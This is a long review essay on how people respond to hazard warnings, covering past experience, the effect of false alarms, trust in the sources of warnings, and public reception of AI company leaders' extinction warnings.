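If people act on what they have lived through, past experience should help predict who evacuates. The broadest test comes from Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016), in *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, who combined 38 studies of responses to real hurricane warnings and 11 of responses to hypothetical ones. Such a meta-analysis pools results so that the quirks of any one storm matter less. Several things had consistent effects on evacuation:

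- official warnings
- living in a mobile home or an area at risk
- seeing storm conditions, or seeing what other people were doing
- expecting severe consequences for oneself

That list does not include past experience of hurricanes. Demographic differences had weaker effects. In Huang's earlier version of the analysis, age had almost no correlation with leaving (an average of –0.01 across 22 studies of real evacuations). Older people have had more years to experience a hurricane, so this is weak evidence that more years of possible experience do not by themselves make people more or less likely to leave. Kates had also found no link between how long people had lived in a place and whether they expected another flood.

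The near-miss experiments suggest why experience might predict so little. A family that lost its home in the last hurricane may leave early, while one that came through unharmed may stay. A survey that records only whether people have been through a hurricane groups these families together, so the two effects can cancel out. This is a reasonable defence of the view, but researchers would also see a weak average effect if experience hardly mattered. They could separate the two explanations by asking people what happened to them last time and what they concluded from it.

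Experience may also influence people before they decide whether to leave, by shaping what they expect a storm to do. Huang found that past hurricane experience, storm conditions and living in a risk area all affected these expectations, with effects similar to those of information from the National Weather Service. When a household then decides whether to leave, an official order or the sight of neighbours packing may matter more than past experience.

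The consistent predictors of evacuation give the view mixed support. People respond to the storm they can see, but official warnings also have a consistent effect. In Huang's study, warnings influenced the decision to evacuate both directly and through the consequences people expected. Warnings alone therefore seem to persuade some people before they have pictured the damage. However, the effect of warnings is hard to separate from the effect of visible conditions, because officials issue their strongest warnings where the storm is worst, and the households that receive them often see the worst weather too.

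### Signs of a virus

Pandemics are a harder test of this view because nobody can see a virus. *The influence of environmental cues on behavioral response* (2025) used surveys of New York State residents at three points in the Covid-19 pandemic, from October 2020 to early summer 2021. The surveys asked about changes in people's surroundings: signs requiring masks or distance, and hand-sanitising stations. Lindell and Perry's model predicts that such cues make people feel more threatened, and that this sense of threat leads them to protect themselves.

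The cues were associated with more protective behaviour at different points in the pandemic, but not through a greater sense of threat. People may have followed the rule on the sign, or cleaned their hands because the dispenser was there.

This is a weak test of whether people must perceive a hazard to take it seriously. Rising water is direct evidence of a flood, but a sign about masks is a rule, and it can stay on the door long after infections have fallen. A neighbour in hospital or a crowded emergency ward would be closer to an environmental cue in the original sense. The surveys do suggest that people can act against an unseen hazard without first becoming more afraid of it, if the action is easy and something nearby prompts it.

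### The risk perception paradox

The main objection to this view is that experience and fear often don't lead people to prepare. Wachinger, Renn, Begg and Kuhlicke (2013) called this the risk perception paradox in a review of research on natural hazards. They found that personal experience and trust in authorities and experts had the most influence on how much risk people perceived, which supports Kates, but that people who understood the risk often did little about it.

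There are three proposed explanations for why people who have lived through a flood may not protect themselves against another. Some people decide that the benefits of living near a river outweigh the danger, some regard protection as the authorities' job, and others lack the money or ability to protect themselves. A more vivid memory of the flood would not help much in any of these cases.

Slovic and colleagues report that flood victims typically return and rebuild on the same site. This is hard to explain by a failure of imagination, because the victims know what a flood there looks like. Federal relief left many people financially better off after a disaster than before it, so rebuilding may have been a sensible choice. People also declined flood insurance even when the government heavily subsidised it, for reasons that were unknown when Slovic and colleagues wrote.

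The evidence is mixed. AAU, an association of research universities, describes a 2020 study of people in Florida and Texas by Gabrielle Wong-Parodi and Dana Rose Garfin. Those who had been through major hurricanes tended to see more risk in the coming season and to say they were taking steps to protect their households, though people may report more preparation than they actually do. After further research with Daniel Relihan, Wong-Parodi and Garfin called for programmes that encourage households to invest in longer-term protection.

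The paradox is consistent with much of the view, because Kates's main claim was about what people can imagine and expect. But it does show that his account explains why people give a hazard low priority better than it explains why they fail to act. One family may expect only a wet cellar because it has never seen a severe flood. Another may have watched the water reach the bedrooms and still not raise the house, most likely because it can't pay for the work or expects someone else to.

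Survey methods may also explain some of the paradox. Many surveys ask people only once, and at the same time, how worried they are and what they have done to prepare. A household that has already raised its house has good reason to feel safer, so preparation can lower perceived risk and make it look as though worried people do nothing. The date of the survey matters too. In LaFollette, a researcher who arrived the week after the flood would have found frightened business owners with full sandbags, while one who came years later would have found neither the fear nor the sandbags. Following the same households from before a flood until several years afterwards would show whether fear fails to produce preparation, or whether both appear and then fade.

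## The view that false alarms wear down belief in later warnings

People have experience of warnings as well as of hazards. A household that has evacuated three times for storms that went elsewhere may be slower to leave the fourth time, a response known as the cry-wolf effect.

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz set out the idea in his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. In his experiments, he told people to expect a painful electric shock and then cancelled it. Each false alarm made the alert system seem less trustworthy, according to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*. For the full hypothesis to hold, people must also notice false alarms in ordinary life and do less about the next warning because they trust it less. Few studies test all of these steps together.

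Carnation, Washington, lies downstream of a 200-foot dam. In July 2020 a crew working on the dam's warning system accidentally set off the siren, and residents who believed they were about to drown jammed the roads. Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time, the mayor drove up to the evacuation site and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. The director of the senior centre, however, thought the alarms had left the centre better prepared.

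Carnation is an extreme case because the alarms came from faulty equipment and nothing was wrong with the dam. Most false alarms about weather come from forecasters who have seen a real storm.

### Tornado deaths where false alarms are common

About three-quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms, but the ratio varies from place to place. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) used this variation to study tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. With other factors held constant, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false alarm ratio. An increase of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and injuries by 14 to 32 percent.

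These effects are large, and they held when the economists calculated the ratio over different areas and periods. But Simmons and Sutter counted casualties and did not observe how people responded to warnings, so the effects may have another cause. Storms in some areas may be harder to forecast, so forecasters there may issue more false alarms and less precise warnings. People in those areas would then die more often even if they had never lost faith in the forecasters.

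### Whether people notice

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, came closer to observing behaviour. After 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, they telephoned 804 people in the counties concerned, usually within a few weeks, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false alarm ratio were less likely to have protected themselves. The estimates imply that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18 percent lower odds of taking any protective action, and 39 percent lower odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing.

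Yet most of these people had not noticed many false alarms. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 meant that false alarms never happened in their area, 65 percent answered 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most of the areas were false. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, the actual share of false warnings in a county did not predict how often people thought false alarms happened, and what people thought did not predict what they did.

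This result is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. If false alarms lead people to ignore warnings by weakening belief, the people who think false alarms are common should be the ones who ignore them. People may learn from false alarms without keeping count of them, or the counties may have differed in some other way that affected how people responded. Everyone asked about a given event lived in the same county, so the study in effect compared 17 counties. Its response rate was only 11 percent. Trainor and colleagues urge significant caution about the result.

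A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), did not find the effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. As in the earlier study, people thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the real one. People who gave higher estimates were *more* likely to take shelter, but so were people who rated the alerts as more accurate. Since a higher false alarm ratio means less accurate alerts, some respondents may not have understood "false alarm" as the researchers meant it.

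In a large regional survey, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015, *False Alarms and Missed Events*) found that people who thought their tornado warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and that people with less trust were less likely to say they would protect themselves in a hypothetical warning. The researchers compared the answers with official records and found that people's views of accuracy partly reflected real errors, including missed tornadoes. However, distrust could also make warnings seem less accurate, because people who already distrust a forecaster may remember more of its mistakes.

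### Six hurricanes in South Carolina

Two hurricanes, Bertha and Fran, threatened South Carolina in the summer of 1996, and the governor ordered almost identical evacuations for both. Both storms came ashore in North Carolina instead. For *Crying Wolf* (1998), Dow and Susan Cutter interviewed residents less than two weeks after Fran. About 42 percent had evacuated for Bertha and 60 percent for Fran, which was stronger. Twenty-one percent said they would stay for the next hurricane, but only a few of them gave false alarms as a reason. More of them thought their home was safe, and 81 percent of this group had not evacuated for either storm.

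In *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd*, Dow and Cutter (2000) then followed 123 residents of one county through four more storms. None of the six storms made landfall in the state.

| Storm | Maximum wind (mph) | Share who evacuated |
|---|---|---|
| Bertha, July 1996 | 115 | 38% |
| Fran, September 1996 | 121 | 46% |
| Bonnie, August 1998 | 115 | 44% |
| Dennis, September 1999 | 104 | 17% |
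| Floyd, September 1999 | 155 | 84% |
| Irene, October 1999 | 109 | 7% |

The number of people who left mostly followed the strength of the storm, whereas it should have fallen each time if false alarms had steadily worn down belief. The only hint of fatigue is that fewer people left for Irene than for the slightly weaker Dennis, but both were only tropical storms by the time they came ashore. These residents had volunteered for further surveys and most had evacuated before, so they were probably readier to leave than their neighbours. A telephone survey of the whole coast found that 64 percent had left for Floyd.

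False alarms may have damaged officials' credibility more than people's willingness to evacuate. In the 1996 interviews, many more people named the Weather Channel as their most reliable source than named the governor's office. Almost half said their decision to leave next time would depend on circumstances, but fewer than 2 percent of this group mentioned official orders. Dow concluded that officials had lost a good deal of credibility, although the interviews took place after both storms and so do not establish how much officials had before. The interviews suggest that people can stop relying on officials and still evacuate if they have another source of information about the storm.

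### When a warning that is probably false is worth acting on

A person who responds less after several false alarms is not necessarily making a mistake. The cost-loss rule is a standard way to work out whether to act on an uncertain forecast. Suppose that protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L* if the hazard arrives, and that the hazard follows a warning with probability *p*. Acting costs *C* every time, while doing nothing costs *pL* on average. Acting therefore pays when

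*C* < *pL*, or equivalently *C*/*L* < *p*.

If three of every four warnings are false, *p* is 0.25, and acting pays whenever protection costs less than a quarter of the loss it prevents. For example, a shopkeeper might spend $200 moving stock upstairs to save $2,000 of goods from a flood. Over four warnings, three of them false, she would spend $800 and save $2,000. If each move cost $600, she would spend $2,400 to save the same $2,000 and would do better to ignore the warnings.

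The rule also shows when more false alarms should change what people do. If the ratio rose from 75 to 85 percent, *p* would fall to 0.15. The shopkeeper should still pay $200 for protection, because that is only a tenth of the loss, but someone whose protection costs a fifth of the loss should stop paying for it.

A household is less likely to be hit after a warning than the official ratio suggests. A tornado warning counts as correct if a tornado touches down anywhere in the warned area. If a quarter of warnings are correct and each tornado hits one house in 100 in that area, a household's chance of being hit after a warning is 0.25 × 0.01, or one in 400. Spending fifteen minutes in a basement is still worthwhile at those odds if it might save a life, but a very expensive precaution would not be.

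### Fewer false alarms, more missed events

Forecasters who issue fewer false alarms also miss more hazards, and an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn shows that this can be costly. In the experiment, described in LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), students played the manager of a road company over 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night brought a $5,000 penalty, so salting lowered the expected cost whenever the chance of freezing was above 20 percent.

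Most of the students received advice from a computer program, which recommended salting at a different chance of frost for each group. There were 18 freezing nights. The last two columns of the table follow from LeClerc's counts:

| Chance of frost at which the program advised salting | Recommendations to salt | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Frosts missed | Cost of always following the advice |
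|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 68% | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 64% | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 53% | 11 | $70,000 |

The advice with the fewest false alarms was the most expensive to follow, and the cheapest advice was wrong in almost two-thirds of its recommendations to salt.

LeClerc analysed the choices of 354 students. Those who received the most false alarms followed the advice less and made worse decisions than those in the 20 percent group. Students in the 40 percent group also followed the advice less, perhaps because they had received no warning of so many frosts, although they rated their trust in the forecasts no lower than the other students did. Cutting false alarms from 64 to 60 percent made no significant difference to trust, decisions or willingness to follow the advice.

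In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) conclude that very high and very low false alarm rates both led to worse decisions. They considered the cry-wolf effect moderate, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015), and wrote that false alarms may be "a subtle contributing factor" when people ignore warnings. However, the groups with more false alarms also received more recommendations, so students may partly have grown tired of being told to salt the roads.

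Tornado forecasters also have to choose between missing more storms and issuing more false alarms. In recent years they have used a higher threshold for warnings, and are more likely to miss tornadoes and to give people less time to take cover, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit, but his study with Sutter gives only limited support for the change. The two researchers estimated that false alarms and warning times had about equal effects on casualties, and concluded that the National Weather Service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by doing the reverse.

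### A larger experiment

*False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices* (Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel, 2023) separated the effects of false alarms from those of missed events. Its 2,000 participants, all UK residents, went through ten imaginary seasons online. In each season they had 500 points, worth £5, and would lose them all if extreme weather came and they had no protection. After seeing a forecast, they stated the most they would pay for protection.

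For nine seasons, one group saw accurate forecasts, another saw forecasts that gave too many warnings, and a third saw forecasts that gave too few. In the tenth season, everyone saw an accurate forecast. When it contained a warning, the group that had seen accurate forecasts offered 330 points on average, and the group that had seen too many warnings offered 305. This cry-wolf effect was small, at 0.2 standard deviations.

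The drop looks even smaller given how often the warnings had been false. About 58 percent were false for the false-alarm group, compared with 25 percent for the accurate group. Judging by that record alone, a warning meant the false-alarm group had a 42 percent chance of losing 500 points, an average loss of 210, yet they still offered 305. Some would have offered extra for certainty, and they could also see the probability stated in the forecast, but they clearly still took the warnings into account.

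People who had experienced many missed events, by contrast, offered more for protection whether or not the final forecast contained a warning. They seem to have concluded that the danger was greater than the forecasts suggested, which is evidence against the idea that any error makes people ignore the forecaster. False alarms from the early seasons affected the final choice about as much as recent ones, while missed events mattered more if they were recent. An early run of false alarms may therefore weaken people's response to warnings for some time.

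### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Casualty records cover real tornadoes over many years, but they also reflect everything else that makes a tornado deadly. Surveys record what people say they did or would do. Trainor and colleagues mostly surveyed people after actual tornadoes, which may have made false alarms seem rarer than they were. Experiments are the best test of cause because the researchers decide who receives the false alarms, but the stakes are a few pounds or dollars.

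Experiments also give unusually clear feedback. The students learned after every decision whether the road had frozen. A family that comes up from the basement may never find out whether a tornado touched down ten miles away, and the National Weather Service has no official way to tell the public that a warning proved false. This could explain why false alarms lower trust in a laboratory but have little effect on residents.

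People also disagree about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked respondents to define the term, 41 percent described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, and some of them spoke of lies. About 7 percent meant a siren test or a malfunction, and a few said there was no such thing as a false alarm with tornadoes.

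The public may therefore not blame officials for many of the warnings that officials record as false. People in South Carolina could watch on television as the hurricanes passed to the north and reasonably conclude that the forecasters had been nearly right. People in Carnation, however, could not take the siren for a close call.

Together, the studies make it likely that false alarms somewhat reduce the response to later warnings, especially when people can see that the alarms were false. They give little support to the fear that a few unnecessary evacuations will lead people to stay at home the next time. The casualty study provides the strongest evidence for a large effect, but it is also the least direct measure of how people respond to warnings.

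### Swine flu in 2009

Pandemic warnings are much rarer than tornado warnings, so each one may affect the sender's reputation more. On 11 June 2009 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic of swine flu, caused by a new H1N1 influenza virus that had reached 74 countries. The WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, said that she expected the pandemic to be moderately severe and that most patients recovered fully. Governments still ordered vaccine on a large scale. France bought 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten.

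In 2010 critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. The British politician Paul Flynn charged in a report to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe that the response had wasted public money and caused unjustified fear. The British Medical Journal reported that some of the experts behind WHO's earlier pandemic guidance had received money from drug companies, and that WHO had not disclosed this. Critics also noticed that shortly before declaring a pandemic, WHO had removed a reference to "enormous numbers of deaths" from a description of pandemics on its website.

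WHO replied that the word "pandemic" described how far a new virus had spread, not how deadly it was, and that commercial interests had not influenced the decision. In 2011, an independent committee led by the American physician Harvey Fineberg found no evidence of wrongdoing, but it criticised WHO for keeping the names of its emergency advisers secret and for lacking a good way to describe severity.

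The death toll was also higher than it had seemed. Laboratories had confirmed about 18,500 deaths, but researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated in 2012 that the virus had killed between about 150,000 and 575,000 people in its first year. The hazard did arrive, so the declaration was not strictly a false alarm. But many people had taken it as a forecast of something far worse, and the four-outcome table has no category for a hazard that arrives in a milder form than expected.

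The clearest sign of lasting damage comes from France, where national health surveys found that the share of adults who viewed vaccination in general unfavourably rose from about 10 percent in 2005 to 38 percent in 2010. Flu vaccination among people aged 65 and over fell from more than 60 percent to about half within a few years. The apparent exaggeration of the swine flu threat probably contributed to this change, but the French had also argued fiercely about the new vaccine's safety and the decision to give it in special centres instead of doctors' surgeries. The same decline did not happen everywhere. In the United States, seasonal flu vaccination rose slightly the winter after the pandemic, although officials had just begun recommending it to almost everyone.

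### Making a false alarm cheaper

Officials may be able to limit the damage from a false alarm by explaining afterwards what happened. A resident who hears that a storm weakened just before it reached the town has less reason to suspect incompetence or lies. This is plausible because many people distinguish reasonable warnings from careless ones, but the evidence is indirect. In the study by Trainor and colleagues, how people defined a false alarm did not predict whether they protected themselves.

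Correcting a false alarm quickly also matters. After Hawaii's false missile alert in 2018, people waited 38 minutes for a second message saying there was no missile. In a later survey, at least one respondent said he could never trust the state's emergency agency again, while others said they would be more ready to take precautions next time.

Better evidence supports stating the probability in the warning. In LeClerc's experiment, students whose program used the 20 percent threshold followed its advice more and made better decisions if they could also see the chance of frost. Their trust also rose, but by too little to rule out chance. In the British experiment, what people would pay depended much more on the stated probability of an extreme season than on their history of false alarms. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* reports that people trusted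 tornado warnings more when the warnings included the likelihood of a tornado.

*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* suggests that unqualified recommendations are more exposed to the cry-wolf effect than probabilities because they convey false certainty. In a game based on the cost-loss rule, unqualified recommendations to take an unusual precaution were less effective than probabilities. Forecasts that combined the two captured most of the benefits of both. Explaining to players how the risk figures led to the recommendations did not appear to be an adequate substitute for giving them the figures.

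If a forecaster gives a tornado a 25 percent chance and none appears, that one outcome doesn't show whether the forecast was accurate. Checking accuracy takes many such forecasts, about a quarter of which should be followed by a tornado. Tornado forecasters build up that kind of record within a few seasons. Health officials who warn of pandemics and people who warn of an AI catastrophe can't, even as others dispute whether earlier AI warnings were false alarms.

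## The view that people weigh the source before the message

People who can't check a warning against a record can still judge whoever sent it. On this view, a family that receives a flood warning considers who sent it before thinking about the flood, and gives little weight to a warning from a source it doubts, however sound the warning is.

### Competence and honesty

In 1953, the psychologists Carl Hovland, Irving Janis and Harold Kelley divided source credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. *Visualizing the Invisible* summarises expertise as the audience's sense that a speaker is able to make correct statements, and trustworthiness as the sense that the speaker is actually making them. Hazard researchers similarly distinguish "ability trust", or confidence in someone's competence, from "intention trust", or confidence in their motives and goodwill. For example, a resident might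 believe the mayor means well but doubt the mayor's competence, while considering the dam's owner expert but self-serving. A better forecasting record would increase the resident's trust in the mayor but not in the owner, whose competence was never in doubt.

Studies often do not separate different kinds of trust. In *How trust shapes individual resilience to natural hazards*, Nicholas, Donovan and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 studies and found that only half measured a single kind.

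Hurricane Irma is a rare case in which researchers could observe what people did after someone publicly attacked forecasters' honesty. As the storm approached Florida in September 2017, the radio host Rush Limbaugh told his listeners that hurricanes are "never as strong as they're reported" and that storm warnings served a climate change agenda, according to Popular Science's *Political rhetoric may impact your hurricane preparedness*. Long, Chen and Rohla (2020), in *Political Storms*, found that 34 percent of likely Trump voters evacuated, compared with 45 percent of likely Clinton voters. The gap remained among people living within 150 metres of each other, who faced much the same wind and water. Earlier hurricanes had produced no such gap.

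The study is strong evidence because it used data from millions of smartphones, as UCLA Anderson Review reports, and so did not depend on what people remembered or chose to say. It is weaker evidence about the cause, since something other than the broadcasts may have divided voters by 2017. Suspicion of the forecasters would also explain only about one in six of the likely Trump voters who stayed, because more than half of the likely Clinton voters stayed too.

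Distrust of officials' motives can also predate a warning. *Communication about environmental health risks* describes interviews with 58 people in Houston's largest shelters after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, nearly all of whom had left home only after the storm struck. Some believed that the authorities had deliberately issued orders and information in a way that benefited affluent neighbourhoods. The researchers did not interview people who had left early for comparison, so the interviews cannot show how many people stayed home because of this suspicion.

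### Which sources move people to leave

Official warnings are among the most consistent predictors of evacuation in the meta-analysis by Huang and colleagues, but people also rely on other sources. In a survey of the US Gulf Coast, *Determinants of Hurricane Evacuation from a Large Representative Sample* reports that the odds of evacuating were 2.1 times as high among people who relied on family for the decision, and 1.9 times as high among those who relied on the media. Relatives may persuade people to leave, or they may make leaving easier by offering transport and a place to stay. People who thought the storm surge was a serious risk had five times the odds of leaving, so perceived surge risk was more strongly associated with evacuation than reliance on either family or the media.

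Trust doesn't always make people more careful. Nicholas and colleagues counted 209 findings on trust and "resilience", a broad term that covers evacuating, preparing, buying insurance and recovering. Trust was associated with more resilience in 58 percent of them and with less in 33 percent. Trust in scientists was consistently associated with more resilience, but only about 3 percent of the findings concerned scientists. Of the findings on trust in government, the most studied kind, 50 percent showed more resilience, 33 percent showed less, and 17 percent showed a mixed effect or none. This count is only a rough guide because it gives small effects the same weight as large ones.

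The negative findings make sense if people who trust a source also believe its reassurances. In rural North America, people with more confidence in the local fire department were less likely to fit sprinklers or fire-resistant siding. In Wenchuan, China, and in Jordan, people who trusted the government more took fewer precautions. Some of these people may have been right to do less, since most of the studies did not check how much protection they really had. By contrast, *The influence of disaster knowledge, official trust, and sources of warning information* reports that people in typhoon-prone areas of China saw greater risk when they had more trust in officials. The survey took place within six months of a typhoon, when official messages would have been about danger.

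People may also trust a warning without acting on it. *Non-evacuation to cyclone shelters and the imperative of implementing disaster-resilient community-based housing* describes a 2022 survey of 362 people in Bangladesh. In it, 94 percent trusted cyclone warnings, up from 54 percent during the great cyclone of 1991, yet 37 percent had not evacuated in the most recent severe cyclone. Even if the 6 percent who did not trust the warnings all stayed, 31 percent of the sample trusted them and stayed. Some lived in sturdy houses and had less reason to go.

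### Trust in government during Covid-19

Han, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in government regarding COVID-19 and its associations with preventive health behaviour*, surveyed 23,733 people in 23 countries in April and May 2020. People who trusted their government more on Covid-19 were more likely to report washing their hands, avoiding crowds and isolating themselves. The researchers ran the analysis in 75 ways to avoid picking a favourable one, and found a positive link every time. In the median result, a person one standard deviation higher in trust was 0.17 standard deviations higher in these behaviours. If that were a simple correlation, trust would account for about 3 percent of the variation in behaviour.

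Among the 7,785 people who answered later surveys, those who had trusted the government more at the start let these habits slip more slowly. But countries with higher average trust did not clearly have better average behaviour, perhaps because strict rules and frightening death tolls also changed what people did.

Larger reviews also find a modest effect. *Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2023) pooled 67 studies with nearly 1.5 million observations and found small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as compliance and vaccination. *Does Political Trust Matter?* (Devine, 2024) found similar results for compliance and other political behaviour in general. *Political trust and health compliance during a health crisis*, a review of 151 studies, concludes that a positive link between trust and compliance is "not self-evident".

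It also matters which sources people trust. *Trust in Institutions, Not in Political Leaders, Determines Compliance in COVID-19 Prevention* reports that trust in national and local institutions predicted mask wearing and social distancing, while trust in national political leaders predicted neither. *Behavioral Changes After the COVID-19 Lockdown in Italy* found that people trusted scientists more than the government during the lockdown, with average trust scores of 5.20 and 3.96 respectively.

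The most direct test of the view is whether the same kind of message works better from a trusted sender. Farzanegan compared countries and found that public information campaigns reduced Covid-19 cases and deaths only where trust in government was high. The view predicts this result, but countries with trusted governments differ from others in many ways that a statistical analysis may not fully account for.

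Han and colleagues also found that the best predictor of trust was whether people thought the government's response was well organised, followed by whether they felt fairly treated and whether they received clear messages. How much people thought they knew about the virus hardly mattered. People therefore seem to have judged competence by visible signs of order, which is reasonable for someone who can't assess the epidemiology. Trust also changed over time. In Germany, the share of people who found the government's Covid-19 information credible fluctuated but fell overall between April 2020 and April 2022, according to *Autonomous and policy-induced behavior change during the COVID-19 pandemic*.

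### When official sources contradict one another

There is less evidence on contradictory warnings, and it is mixed. Nicholas and colleagues cite research in the Philippines in which inconsistent or unclear messages on television and radio discouraged people from evacuating. At Three Mile Island, however, most of those who fled gave conflicting information as a reason. When warnings conflict, people may act on what they already feared. Residents of the Philippines were familiar with storms and had mostly survived them, while few people in Pennsylvania had any experience of a reactor accident.

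In 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slowdown in AI development, while President Trump dismissed warnings about human extinction. Most of his voters still saw AI as at least a moderate risk to humanity, but they agreed less about what to do. Forty-four percent of them wanted to pause AI development, compared with 58 percent of Harris voters. Landymore reports that 40 percent of Trump voters and 28 percent of Harris voters wanted it to continue. A single poll can't separate the president's influence from opinions his voters already held.

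### Distrusted but thought sincere

By the usual measures, the heads of AI companies are poor messengers. A Quinnipiac University poll in late September 2026 found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in them, including 45 percent who had none, while only 3 percent trusted them a lot. Yet in a Politico poll earlier that month, only 26 percent said leaders who warn that AI could kill humanity are marketing their products. About half thought the leaders believed their own warnings, according to The Express Tribune.

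If both samples represent the same public, at least 48 percent of adults would distrust the leaders without dismissing the warnings as marketing, because the 26 percent who suspected marketing could make up only part of the 74 percent who distrusted the leaders. At least 24 percent would distrust the leaders while thinking them sincere.

These opinions are compatible because Quinnipiac asked about trust in general and Politico asked about one statement. A person can accept that Dario Amodei is honestly afraid of AI and still distrust him because he is building it anyway. People may also more readily believe a statement that seems to hurt the speaker, as when a car maker admits that its brakes fail.

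Distrust of AI company leaders may matter more when they propose a remedy than when they warn of a hazard. In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask 1,184 US adults, who were not a nationally representative sample, what they would tell the heads of AI companies. Thirty-two percent raised corporate responsibility and trust. One woman wanted strict outside regulation in which the companies "should have no involvement", because she thought profit would influence their decisions. Someone with her view could believe a company's warning and still reject its proposed remedy.

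### The argument that danger advertises power

Some critics deny that these warnings hurt the companies at all. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* that the companies have to persuade investors and customers that AI is worth the money, because it is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative. Warning that AI could end civilisation makes it sound powerful, and therefore capable of routine work such as answering office email. Serazio doesn't accuse anyone of lying, but concludes that the warnings are part of the sales pitch "intentional or not", though the danger may also be real.

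He points out that much the same thing happened in March 2023, when Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others signed an open letter calling for a pause. Hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed. Fear may have attracted the money, but the sequence does not show that it did, because investors also saw the products improve during those years.

Serazio's other research gives some reason to doubt him. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promised empowerment and efficiency. Advertisements show AI organising book clubs and writing fan letters. If danger helped sell AI to households, companies would presumably include it in their advertising. He could answer that the commercials are for households and the warnings impress investors, but he would then need evidence about investors.

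Other critics propose different motives. Some think talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as plagiarism and water use. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies persuade a government that AI is too dangerous for anyone but a few large firms.

### The reply

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) calls all of these stories "clearly false". He argues that the company leaders held these fears before they had companies, that researchers outside the companies share them, and that the supposed plot would be very stupid.

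Alexander has good evidence on the dates. Amodei was debating strategy on dangerous superintelligence in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped AI organisations could be made to cooperate on safety. Alexander also quotes the *New Yorker*'s account of Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei hired that year. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI laboratories to avoid an arms race, and recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win.

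This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fear to sell a product, but it doesn't rebut Serazio, whose argument allows the fear to be sincere. People who expected AI to become immensely powerful were probably more likely both to fear it and to found AI companies. A long-held belief can also become commercially useful, and the person who holds it may then express it more often. The early record supports the leaders' honesty about what they believe, but is weaker evidence of why they choose to say it at a particular moment.

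Whether the plot would be stupid depends on how buyers react to danger. Airlines concluded long ago that danger drives customers away. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, cites the historian Richard Popp's finding that by the 1930s airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements. Any of these might make a reader think of a crash. On this evidence, a company that says its product could kill everyone is making a serious business mistake.

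The comparison with airlines is imperfect, though, because a passenger wants an uneventful trip and gains nothing from a more powerful aircraft, while an investor in AI is paying for power. A company might also gain from a warning that hurts its industry as a whole. Gioino reports that, according to Amodei, Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky than competitors'. The warnings could therefore help Anthropic by making its rivals look reckless, which differs from Serazio's claim that danger makes AI look powerful.

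The warnings also harm the companies politically, since most Americans wanted them to slow down or stop. This weakens the simplest version of the hype argument more than the argument about regulatory capture, because a large firm might accept strict rules if they hurt smaller competitors more. To test the sales claim directly, researchers could show some investors and business customers a company's extinction warning, show others a neutral statement, and compare how much each group would pay for the company's shares or products.

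### Whether outside experts are independent evidence

Alexander also argues that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Seventy-two percent wanted AI safety research to have higher priority.

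Alexander also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning and became prominent critics in 2023. He writes that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though he notes that Hinton had just left Google. The third winner, Yann LeCun, says he isn't worried, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. A listener who discounts Amodei's fear because Amodei has a company to promote should discount LeCun's confidence for the same reason.

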